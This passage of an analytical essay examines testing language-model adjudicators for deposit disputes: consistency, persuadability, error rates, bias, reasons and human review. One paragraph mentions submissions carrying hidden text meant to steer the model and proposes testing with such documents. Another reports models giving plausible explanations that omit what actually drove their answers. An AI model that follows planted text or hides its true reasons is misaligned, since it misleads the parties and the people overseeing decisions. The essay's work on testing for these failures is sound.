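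*Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (Choi, 2026) tests language models as interpreters of legal texts. The models' judgments were highly sensitive to the wording of the question, the processing of the output and the choice of model. This result can be consistent with Katz and Zamir's finding of low variability, because a model can give steady answers to one set of instructions and then change many of them when someone rewrites a sentence.

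The order of the evidence can also affect a model's decision. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases, varying only whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first and whether the model had to give a provisional view of guilt before its final decision. Order clearly affected GPT-4o, and the effects were similar but smaller in GPT-5.2. Improving the prompts according to current advice didn't reliably remove these effects in either model.

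People, including judges, are open to the same influences, so this doesn't make the machine worse than a human adjudicator. But a deposit scheme may always show the software the landlord's claim first, because the landlord is making the claim. If the side presented first has an advantage, landlords would then have it in every case.

Each test file should therefore go through the software four times: twice unchanged, once with the submissions reworded and once with the parties' evidence in the opposite order. If 3 of 300 results differ between the unchanged runs and 12 differ after rewording, that suggests chance would determine about 100 of the imagined scheme's 10,000 decisions a year, and wording could sway about 400. Running each case several times and taking the most common answer can reduce the first number, but it doesn't help a tenant whose phrasing puts her at a disadvantage in every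 run.

### Giving one side a better advocate

An adjudicator must be open to argument, or there is no point in hearing the parties, but one who always sides with the better writer isn't judging the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, designed an experiment to measure where a model falls between these extremes.

The experiment used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent shows that competent lawyers can reach different answers, so the experiment does not need a known correct answer for each case. Some models acted as advocates and wrote stronger or weaker arguments for each side. Others acted as judges and read the facts with one argument from each side. The facts and the law stay the same, so if a model's ruling changes when the stronger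 advocate switches sides, the advocacy caused the change.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a model rules for the landlord in 65 of 100 runs when the landlord has the stronger advocate, and in 40 of 100 when the tenant does. The 25-point gap is due to advocacy. A gap of zero would also be worrying, because it might mean that the arguments no longer affected the model's decisions.

Suttle and Lillis cite earlier research in which larger models, and models that reason step by step before answering, were harder to persuade. They chose countries of different sizes because models seem to know American law best. A model may know less about Irish law and so be easier to persuade with a skilful argument about it, and the same could be true of the rules of a single deposit scheme.

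A false premise can also sway a model. When Ho and Martin had a model answer questions from a real appeal, one question misstated what an earlier case had decided, and the model's answer treated the misstatement as true and built on it. They also had a model write questions for the judges to ask, and its questions covered each issue in proportion to its space in the briefs. Human judges often ask about what the parties left out. If a deposit model behaves the same way, a landlord's four pages about wine could lead it to overlook a tenant's single line about a radiator.

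The scheme can check whether good writing sways the machine by having a lawyer rewrite the weaker submission in fifty files without adding any facts. The human panel should also decide both versions of each file, because good writing sways people too, and the scheme needs to measure how much more it sways the machine.

A submitted document can also contain text meant to steer the model, which a human reader may never notice. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that uses a model to judge whether one text imitates another too closely, and reports that the effect of inputs written to manipulate the software's scores is unknown. The operators of a scheme that pays out money can't leave that question open, so they should ask someone outside the development team to prepare such documents and add them to the test.

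### A test for the deposit scheme

Before testing the machine, the people running the imagined scheme have to define a correct decision. They might count the machine as agreeing with the panel if the two awards are within £20 of each other. They might call an error serious if the award is more than £300 off, or if the machine's decision did not take into account a document that settles the case. If they choose these definitions after seeing the results, they will be tempted to pick definitions that let the machine pass.

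The scheme then draws 300 recent files at random and removes the old decisions. Three experienced adjudicators independently decide each file using the original evidence, then discuss it and agree on one answer. The machine decides the same files. The test has to use the complete system, including the online form and the instructions, because the form may lose the text message.

Suppose the machine agrees with the panel in 276 of the 300 cases, or 92%. Another 300 files would have given a slightly different figure. The usual rough margin of error is

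1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 300) ≈ 0.031

or about three percentage points either way. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for high percentages, gives a 95% interval of about 88% to 95%. Across 10,000 disputes a year, the machine would disagree with such a panel in roughly 540 to 1,160 cases. If the scheme has set a minimum of 90%, it can't yet claim that the machine meets it. Testing 1,200 files instead of 300 would cut the margin in half.

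Rare, grave errors are harder to measure. If the true rate were 1%, the panel would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of finding none in 300 cases. Finding none is therefore still consistent with a rate of up to about 1%, which is 100 grave errors a year. To lower that limit to ten a year, the scheme would need about 3,000 files without a grave error. This is another reason for the veto on disputes that can cause serious, irreversible harm.

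The 92% also needs to be compared with a human adjudicator's result. The scheme asks a fourth adjudicator, who is not on the panel, to decide the same 300 files under normal working conditions. She agrees with the panel in 282 of them, or 94%. The table separates the files on which the panel members initially agreed from those on which they initially disagreed. These figures, like the others, are invented.

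| Panel members' separate decisions | Files | Machine disagrees with the panel | Fourth adjudicator disagrees with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 255 | 11 | 4 |
| At least one differed | 45 | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 300 | 24 | 18 |

The panel members disagreed in 45 cases, or 15%. In those cases the machine did about as well as the fourth adjudicator. It would be unfair to call all 13 of its disagreements errors, because it may have sided with a competent minority. The machine's 11 disagreements on clear cases are more serious. They correspond to about 370 disputes a year, compared with about 130 for the human adjudicator.

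The gap between 92% and 94% could be luck. Suppose the machine and the fourth adjudicator both disagreed with the panel on the same eight files. That leaves 16 files where only the machine disagreed and 10 where only she did. Tossing a coin 26 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. So the test can't show whether the machine is worse than she is or just as good.

An average can also hide a high error rate in one type of case. If 15 of the 300 files involve a leak and the machine gets 6 of them wrong, it fails in 40% of leak cases while still scoring 92% overall. Somebody has to read all 24 disagreements, look for a common cause and count how many favoured each side. If 20 of the 24 favoured the landlord, about 670 tenants a year would receive less than the panel would have given them. The scheme should also compare error rates between groups of tenants and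 landlords to help ensure that its decisions are impartial.

### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of instructions. Replacing the model in effect replaces the adjudicator in every case. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls the choice of a language model an exercise of legal judgment. He works for Filevine, which sells legal software, but Choi's finding that answers depend on the model supports him. Ho and Martin want courts to test models across prompts and versions, and against human baselines.

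A new model can have the same average score as the old one and still decide cases differently. Suppose it also agrees with the panel in 276 of 300 cases, but gets 15 wrong that the old model got right and 15 right that the old model got wrong. The score is still 92%, but about 1,000 disputes a year would end differently. The scheme should compare the two versions case by case and read the cases where the outcome changed.

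The first test costs the most because three adjudicators have to make 900 decisions between them, nearly two years' work for one person deciding 500 a year. After that, the scheme can test new versions on the same files at almost no cost. The scheme must keep the files secret, because a supplier that sees them can adjust the software until it passes. It should also replace some of them every year so that the test covers new kinds of dispute, such as tenants damaging electric car chargers.

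Suppliers that provide a model over the internet can change it without the scheme's operators noticing, so the contract should fix the version and require notice before any change, including a change to the instructions. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one has passed testing, people should decide the disputes until it passes.

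## Giving both parties an impartial hearing and reasons

Procedural fairness means giving each party notice of the case, a chance to answer the other side's evidence, an impartial adjudicator and reasons. A machine could agree with the expert panel on all 300 test files and still treat a tenant unfairly. If the scheme never showed her the landlord's photographs, she had no chance to explain them, even if the award was right.

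Peluso Lopes relies partly on laboratory studies by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, in which people thought a result fairer if the disputants had more control over presenting their evidence. Another psychologist, Tom Tyler, says people also judge a procedure by whether the authority seemed to be trying to be fair and whether it was even-handed. Software can be even-handed, but it may be harder to convince a losing tenant that it was trying to be fair.

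### What the published standards leave open

UNESCO issued guidelines for AI in courts and tribunals in late 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025), they contain 15 principles, with recommendations for every stage of a system's life. The law firm OlarteMoure's summary, *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*, lists transparency, security, auditability and human oversight among the principles. It also reports that 44% of the justice workers surveyed already used AI tools but only 9% had received training, which makes good human oversight hard to rely on.

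The guidelines are for judicial institutions and individual judges, according to CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*, so a deposit scheme or a marketplace would have to adopt them voluntarily. It would also have to decide what the principles require in practice. "Auditability" means that someone can inspect the system, but the word doesn't specify who inspects it, how often, or how large a gap between two groups of litigants counts as a failure.

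In its standards, the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution, a professional body, calls on providers, including private ones, to treat the parties equally, disclose conflicts of interest in advance and make the service easy to use. Disclosure is a weak remedy for a financial conflict, because a scheme can disclose that landlords' fees pay its staff and still depend on those fees. "Equally" is vague, since it could mean giving both parties the same form or giving extra help to a party who can't fill it in.

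The table turns each principle into a duty for the system and a check.

| Principle | What the system must do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reach the party, in a language they read, before a deadline starts | Phone people who never replied and ask whether they saw the notice |
| Answering the other side | Show each party everything the software will read, and leave time to reply | Compare the log of the software's inputs with what each party received |
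| Impartiality | Give the same result whoever pays, wrote the rules or appears often | Swap names and letterheads, then run the case again |
| Independence | Keep anyone with a stake in the outcome away from the instructions | Have an outsider rerun old cases before and after each change |
| Equal treatment | Make no more mistakes against one group than against another | Compare wrongful refusals by group |
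| Reasons | State the facts that produced the result | Change one of those facts and run the case again |
| Access | Offer phone, paper, an interpreter and a helper | Count who gives up at each step |

### Notice and the other side's evidence

Tenants in deposit disputes are hard to notify because the tenancy is over, and the address the scheme holds may be the flat they have just left. Suppose the imagined scheme phones 100 tenants who never replied, and 30 say they never saw the notice. If the tenant doesn't reply in 2,000 of its 10,000 disputes a year, the scheme probably decides about 600 disputes a year without the tenant knowing.

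Parties find it harder to answer the other side's evidence when an LLM decides the dispute, because the model can use information that neither party submitted. It may have learned in training that cheap carpets last five years, or it may find a manufacturer's web page. The landlord can't contest a figure he has never seen. The scheme should restrict the model to the file and the published rules, and require it to cite a document or rule that supports each finding. Staff can then sample decisions and look for findings that lack this support.

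The AI's summaries also need checking. Linna and Linna argue that if an AI's output supports a judicial decision, the process that produced the output must be transparent and open to challenge. So both parties should see any summary the decision relies on.

The scheme could also send both parties its provisional findings and give them five days to object. A tenant who had reported a leak would know from the finding "nobody reported a leak" that her message went missing. This would add five days to a decision that takes minutes, but the parties currently wait ten weeks.

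### How a system comes to favour one side

In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato wrote that computers would have no bias unless people programmed it into them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes him but adds that algorithms can learn bias from past human decisions. A system can also favour one side because of who pays for it, writes its rules or uses it most often.

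In England, the landlord, not the tenant, chooses which authorised scheme protects the deposit, so a scheme known for ruling against landlords may lose customers. Suppose two versions of a scheme's software are both 92% accurate, with 24 errors each. One version's errors favour landlords and tenants equally, while 20 of the other's favour landlords. Landlords will complain less about the biased version, so a manager who looks only at accuracy and customer complaints would choose it without meaning to cheat anyone.

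Rules can tilt the result even if the software applies them perfectly. The carpet formula gives the landlord £200 because it assumes a life of ten years. If a landlords' association supplied the table of expected lives and put carpets at fifteen, the same formula would give

£400 × (15 − 5) / 15 ≈ £267

If tenants lose 1,000 such disputes, the extra £67 in each adds up to about £67,000. Leaving a question about leaks off the form would have a similar effect and would be harder to notice.

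A letting agent with 300 disputes a year can learn which photographs and phrases work on the software, while most tenants see only one decision. Chen and colleagues warn that people may exploit a system whose reasoning is easy to follow. Their example is a reckless driver who paints her car black because the software fines drivers of flashy cars more heavily. Linna and Linna ask how to stop parties who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage over those who don't. Publishing anonymised decisions would give tenants' advisers some of the agent's knowledge. It would also teach more people the tricks, but it would help outsiders spot them.

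To test for favouritism towards regular users, the scheme can put a large agent's letterhead on a private landlord's submission, without changing the facts, and check that the award stays the same. Tenants and landlords should also have equal votes in setting the table of expected lives, and the scheme's income shouldn't depend on which side wins.

### Equal accuracy, unequal mistakes

Overall accuracy counts a wrong decision against a tenant the same as a wrong decision against a landlord. The invented figures below are for 1,000 test files, half from tenants fluent in English and half from tenants who struggle with it. To keep the arithmetic simple, one side wins everything in each case.

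| | Fluent tenants | Tenants with limited English |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant should win | 250 | 250 |
| Machine wrongly finds for the landlord | 20 (8%) | 35 (14%) |
| Landlord should win | 250 | 250 |
| Machine wrongly finds for the tenant | 20 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 92% |

The machine is right in 460 of 500 cases both for tenants who struggle with English and for those who don't. But a tenant with a good case loses 14% of the time in the first group and 8% of the time in the second. Landlords of tenants in the first group also benefit, because the machine rarely makes a mistake against them.

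Suppose the scheme brings all these error rates to 8%. Rejections may still be wrong more often in one group if tenants who struggle with English bring a case only when it is strong. Say 350 of their 500 cases deserve to succeed. The machine wrongly rejects 28 of those and rightly rejects 138 of the other 150, so about 17% of the losing tenants in this group should have won. Among the fluent tenants, the figure is 8%. When the groups differ in their share of good cases, an imperfect machine generally can't equalise both the error rates and the share of rejections that are wrong. The scheme's designers have to choose, and it makes sense to give priority to equalising the risk that a good case is rejected. But rejections of tenants who struggle with English are then more likely to be wrong and deserve a closer look.

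A random sample may contain too few people from a small group to measure the group's error rate. If a tenth of tenants have limited English and half of them have the better case, a test of 300 files includes only about 15 such tenants. Error rates of 8% and 14% would then mean about one and two mistakes, respectively. The scheme should therefore collect extra files from small groups. It can invite tenants to disclose their language or background voluntarily, and keep the answers out of the file that the machine reads.

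A system with equal error rates can still be unfair. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes fair outcomes from fair procedure and fair structure, where structure means who sets a system's objectives and has a say in its development. Its example is hiring software that recommends every group at the same rate, though applicants have no way to correct a result and people with disabilities had no part in its development. In the deposit scheme, a table of carpet lifespans written by landlords alone would be unfair even if error rates were balanced.

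### People who never finish the form

Tests of accuracy don't include tenants who give up halfway through the form. The scheme should therefore count how many people start it and where they stop, and compare the figures for people who use a phone, ask for an interpreter or need more time. If many stop at the page that asks for an "inventory", the scheme can replace or explain the word.

LLMs can help by taking a party's account by voice, translating it and asking follow-up questions, though some people will still need to speak to a person by phone. An assistant that tidies up a tenant's account can also change its meaning. It might turn "The radiator was always dripping" into "the radiator leaked once". The tenant should see the rewritten version in her own language and be able to correct it, and the adjudicator, human or machine, should also get the original. To test the translation, the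 scheme can submit the same facts in English, Polish and Bengali and compare the awards.

### Whether people think a machine is fair

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on this with American adults. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read one short story about John Smith. Depending on the story, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail before a drugs trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he always lost. The stories also differed in who decided (a human or an algorithm), whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow and repeat the reasoning. Readers rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story, with 5,086 people. The table shows the average change in the fairness rating.

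| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Anyone can follow the reasoning | +0.305 | +0.295 |

Readers saw a benefit in a hearing even before an algorithm, and in the second experiment that benefit did not clearly differ from the benefit of a hearing before a human. The gains from a hearing and from clear reasoning add up to 0.582, which roughly cancels the loss from using an algorithm. Readers therefore rated an algorithm that provided a hearing and clear reasoning about as fair as a human who provided neither.

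Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It compares a good machine procedure with a poor human one, and if the human also holds a hearing and gives clear reasons, the human procedure again does better. The comparison is still relevant to a deposit scheme, because the scheme's human adjudicators hold no hearings either.

The kind of case affected scores more than the kind of adjudicator did. In the first experiment, the human arbitrator in the camera story scored about 3.6, while the algorithm that decided bail scored about 4.2. The retailer's terms had forced John into arbitration, which may explain the low score, but the experiment didn't test this.

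The stories described both kinds of adjudicator as highly competent, yet readers doubted the algorithm's competence. In an exploratory analysis of the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the fairness gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. Beliefs about whether the adjudicator understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to speak for only 2.0%. These shares depend on a strong assumption that, according to Chen and colleagues, nobody can verify from the data. If the shares are roughly right, publishing good test results could improve a scheme's reputation more than making its chatbot friendlier.

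The readers were judging someone else's imaginary loss, at a time when most people had not used a language model. Sela (2018), in *Can Computers Be Fair?*, compared how disputants themselves experienced online mediation and arbitration when software ran the process and when people did, and proposed an instrument for measuring how fair the process felt to them. Software in 2018 couldn't discuss a dispute with the parties, so a scheme today would gain more from adapting Sela's instrument than from relying on scores from that time.

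More recent survey responses are mixed. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents rated the fairness of AI recommendations 2.92 out of 5 on average. They were slightly more positive about whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, averaging 3.29 for legal consultation and 3.28 for mediation. But people can ignore advice or walk away from mediation, so these ratings are weak evidence of how they would view binding decisions.

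*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng on AI judges. They found a general preference for human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority group did, perhaps because some of them trust human judges less. A scheme should ask its own users which they prefer, because a national average may not describe them.

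### Feeling heard and being heard

Suppose one tenant tells her story to a chatbot that thanks her, repeats her main points and says it understands how stressful this must be, but a fault prevents her attachments from reaching the model that decides the case. Another tenant fills in a bare form, and the model takes the text message he submitted into account. Only the second tenant has actually been heard, although the first feels that she has been.

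Peluso Lopes explains that people value the chance to speak even when it is unlikely to affect the result. Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people apply social habits to computers. A polite interface can therefore make an unfair process feel fair, in which case a satisfaction survey won't detect the unfairness.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Chen and colleagues quote, thought adjudication was special because it let the parties take part in the decision by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. By that standard, someone has been heard only if a good argument could have changed the result. A scheme can test this with the files of tenants who lost. A lawyer adds to a copy of each file a new document that ought to reverse the decision, such as a plumber's report confirming the leak. If the human panel changes its decision in 90 files and the machine does so in only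 60 of those, a third of those 90 tenants did not get a hearing from the machine.

Feeling heard affects whether people accept a decision. Provisional findings can help the parties feel heard if they restate each party's best point and answer it.

### Reasons the tenant can use

A losing tenant might receive this decision:

> We have carefully considered all the evidence. On the balance of probabilities, the tenant is responsible for the damage. After allowing for fair wear and tear, we award the landlord £200.

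This reasoning could apply to any carpet. It mentions neither the radiator nor the text message, so the tenant can't tell whether the software rejected her explanation or never processed it. If she appealed, she would have to guess what the mistake was.

The main European ruling on such explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed very good credit, which contradicted that rating.

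The Court held that when a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must help them understand and contest the result. It must also be short and clear, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough. A system's complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain it. For a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain any difference between the rating it had used and the one it had sent her.

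Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy, but the Court ruled that a company can't automatically withhold everything on that ground. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see. A scheme should therefore make sure its contract with a software supplier lets it hand over this information. UK courts aren't bound by the ruling but may take it into account.

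An adequate decision in the carpet dispute could read:

> The landlord has to prove that the tenant stained the carpet. His photographs show a reddish-brown mark beside the radiator, which he says is wine. The tenant says the radiator leaked, and she sent us the text message she used to report the leak to him on 14 January. He does not dispute receiving it. The mark could be wine or rusty water, so he has not proved his claim. The tenant receives the full £400. When we ran the case again without the text message, the landlord received £200. He can ask a person to review this decision within 14 days.

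The landlord now knows why he lost. If he has a dated photograph showing the stain before the leak began, he knows it is worth sending. The sentence about the text message also gives him the kind of comparison the Court described.

### Checking that the reasons are the real ones

That decision reads well, but if an LLM wrote it, the reasons may not be what produced the result. An LLM produces both the result and the reasons by predicting text piece by piece. Once it has awarded the landlord £200, it will probably go on to give a good argument for £200, even if it made the award because of his professional letterhead or because his evidence came first. Asking for reasons before the result doesn't solve the problem, because the model may already favour one side when it starts writing.

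In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on new questions where it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may be more reliable, but the people running a scheme can't assume so without testing them.

This also limits how far Chen and colleagues' findings apply to a scheme that uses an LLM. The clear reasoning their readers liked was a flowchart, which anyone could follow to reach the same decision. An LLM's written reasons look just as clear, but a reader can't use them to repeat the process that produced them.

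The scheme can test whether the reasons are real by changing a fact and running the case again:

1. Remove the fact that the decision treats as decisive, along with anything that refers to it. If the tenant's message goes, the landlord's reply to it must go too.
2. Run both versions 20 times, since the model's answers can vary by chance.
3. Restore the fact, then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the letterhead, and run the case another 20 times.

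Suppose the landlord gets nothing in 19 of 20 runs with the message, and £200 in 17 of 20 without it. The message clearly affected the result. If he still gets nothing in 19 runs without it, the message may not have been the real reason. But the photographs may also have been too weak to prove his claim even without the message, so someone has to read the new decisions. If they rely on the lack of proof, and the original decision gave that as a second reason, the original explanation may well have been accurate.

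The scheme could estimate how often this happens across its whole caseload by repeating the test on 200 decisions. Suppose removing the decisive fact changes the result in 150 of them, and another 30 gave a second reason that was sufficient alone. The stated reasons don't explain the result in the remaining 20, or 10%. At that rate, the imagined scheme would issue about 1,000 such decisions a year.

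Passing the test shows that the stated fact mattered, but something else may have mattered as well. The scheme therefore has to change the letterhead in a separate run. It should also vary other details that ought to be irrelevant, such as the tenant's name, though it can't try them all.

Misleading reasons do harm even when the award is correct. They make it harder for a party to decide whether to appeal, and a party who does appeal may argue against a point that never affected the result.

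## Choosing what human reviewers and appeals must do

The usual remedy for a machine's mistakes is to have a person check its work, either by approving every draft decision before it takes effect or by rehearing a case when a party appeals. Either arrangement can fail, and a scheme's operators can measure how badly before they rely on it.

### Checking takes longer than drafting

Vos finds it so hard to separate machine-made from machine-assisted decisions mainly because AI can give a judge "assistance" in much less time than the judge needs to check it. A program that a court bought for legal research can also answer the question in dispute. Under guidance in England and Wales, judges should check anything an AI tool gives them before relying on it, but Vos thinks some may well be tempted to work outside such guidance.

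In the imagined deposit scheme, an adjudicator who decides 500 disputes a year spends a little over three hours on each. Two reviewers who sign all 10,000 of the machine's drafts have 19 minutes for each. Suppose it takes 45 minutes to read both submissions, open the photographs and compare them with the draft. Two reviewers couldn't do that for every dispute, however conscientious they were. The scheme would need 7,500 hours of review a year, or nearly five reviewers. That is still far fewer than the 20 adjudicators it would need without the machine, so it could pay for proper checking and keep most of the savings.

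A practical way to draw Vos's line is by the reviewer's own knowledge of the file. Before she signs, she should be able to explain, without looking at the draft, what each party claims and which evidence supports it, because otherwise the machine has made the decision.

### How people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a draft that the evidence contradicts, or to fail to look for something the draft leaves out. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students a computer aid that pointed out events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to flag an event, those students missed it about four times in ten, while students without the aid missed almost none.

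The second form is more dangerous for the tenant with the leaking radiator, because the reviewer has to think of asking about a leak that the draft never mentions. If the draft said "nobody reported a leak", she could check that.

Rare mistakes are also harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for a tool in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. As the machine improves, a reviewer of its drafts may have the same problem, because she will see hundreds of good drafts between bad ones.

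Software called Learned Hand drafts rulings for judges in Los Angeles. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the district attorney, Nathan Hochman, and an unnamed judge outside the pilot raise the related worry that a judge who sees a draft before forming a view will start from the draft's conclusion. Psychologists call this anchoring, and experiments have found it in professional judges.

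The court requires judges in the pilot to review and edit each draft. Edits are little evidence that a judge reviewed the substance, since improving the prose is enough to meet the editing requirement. The software also compares every sentence of a draft with the sources it cites. This helps catch invented precedents but can't reveal an exhibit that the draft ignores.

### What judges did with risk scores

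The best experiments on judges and software concern bail in the United States. Many courts there use the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses an arrested person's age and criminal record to score their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. The score leads to a recommendation, and the judge decides whether to follow it.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) described their trial as the first to randomise whether a judge saw such scores in real criminal cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of the cases. The judge could require cash bail or release the person on a signature. A decision counted as an error if the judge required cash from someone who would have attended court and committed no crime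 without it, or released someone on a signature who then missed court or committed a crime.

Nobody can observe what a person who had to pay bail would have done if released without paying, so the researchers couldn't calculate the judge's error rate directly. But chance had determined which cases came with a recommendation, so they could estimate how much the recommendation changed that rate. They found no significant improvement. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. A language model tried in the judge's place also did worse.

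The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where it was available, and the judge's decisions matched the formula in 69.9% of the cases where the judge never saw its output. The recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, which suggests the judge was not rubber-stamping it. A deposit scheme that reports only how often its reviewers approve drafts reveals very little about how much the drafts influence them. To measure that, it would also have to withhold the draft in some randomly chosen cases and compare the results.

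A larger experiment in Utah is closer to a deposit dispute, because judges there made the first bail decision on paper, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 of these cases. Judges departed from the recommendation in about 58% of cases when they couldn't see it and 52% when they could. In most of these disagreements, the judge required cash bail although the formula had recommended release without it. Again, showing judges the recommendation reduced disagreement by about six percentage points, but these raw figures can't show whether the decisions got better.

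*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that AI recommendations have at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that there is no evidence of over-reliance. One study of sentencing in Virginia found that the recommendations lost influence over time. These results may seem to show that judges are not prone to automation bias.

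But a judge who often overrides an algorithm may not improve on its decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it and others made worse ones. The better judges paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. In the Virginia study, judges who departed from the recommendation tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. A scheme should therefore choose reviewers by how often their changes are right, and check whom those changes hurt.

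We can also learn only so much about draft decisions from bail. A judge given a risk score still has to weigh the case and write the decision. A language model's draft already contains findings of fact and reasons, so a reviewer can adopt it without doing that work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document-generating software out of their review.

### What judges do with language models

American federal judges have little experience with AI drafts so far. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 1.8% of judges surveyed said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents. In response to another question, 4.5% said they used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". Some judges may not want to admit to using AI to make decisions.

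The largest experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, got training in using JudgeGPT, an assistant that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of Pakistani judgments and statutes. The second, of 180, got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the third, of 182, got only the general course.

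In a district where about a fifth of the judges had early access and the specific training, courts resolved roughly 1,850 (6.3%) more cases a year. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases didn't rise and may have fallen slightly. This is reassuring about speed but weak evidence of accuracy, because litigants don't appeal mistakes they don't notice. The rate at which higher courts reverse the decisions would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect it to take several years to measure.

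They also had GPT compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. GPT chose the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for the trained JudgeGPT users, against 42% for the control group. GPT agreed with two Pakistani lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But neither GPT nor the lawyers could tell from an opinion whether the judge had believed the right witness.

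The chat logs come closest to answering Vos's question. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to explain the law, a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently decided on the conclusion and wanted help writing the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little guidance. These are shares of prompts, not cases, and judges may have rejected the answers. But judges who could choose how to use an assistant regularly asked it to do part of the judging.

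JudgeGPT answered judges' questions, whereas a reviewer in the deposit scheme would receive a finished decision before thinking about the case. None of these studies gave judges or arbitrators complete drafts with known mistakes and counted how many they corrected, so a scheme has to test this with its own reviewers.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer can correct a wrong draft, but she can also spoil a correct one. The error rate after review is

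e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of correct drafts that she wrongly changes. The first half counts the errors she leaves in place, and the second half counts the ones she adds.

Suppose the imagined scheme's machine is wrong in 8% of cases, and its reviewers correct 40% of the errors and spoil 2% of the correct drafts:

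0.08 × 0.60 + 0.92 × 0.02 ≈ 0.066

Reviewers would correct 320 errors a year and add 184, so the scheme would issue 664 wrong decisions instead of 800. If they corrected only 20% of the errors and still added 184, it would issue 824 wrong decisions (8.2%), which is worse than having no review.

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
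| 8% | 40% | 2% | 6.6% |
| 8% | 20% | 2% | 8.2% |
| 8% | 40% | 4% | 8.5% |
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 3.2% |

There are more than eleven correct drafts for every wrong one, so reviewers who spoil 2% of the correct drafts have to correct at least 23% of the wrong ones to make up for the errors they add. If the machine's error rate fell to 2%, they would have to correct 98%. Reviewers who improved the old machine's decisions can therefore make a more accurate machine's decisions worse without changing how they work.

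Experiments in other fields show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of them was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

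These results don't show that adding a reviewer always makes a good machine's decisions worse. A person and a machine together can do worse than the better of the two alone but still do better than the weaker one, and the experiments covered many tasks besides law. But designers of a scheme can't assume that a person and a machine will correct each other's mistakes. That is more likely if the reviewer has information the machine lacks, such as what the tenant said in a phone call.

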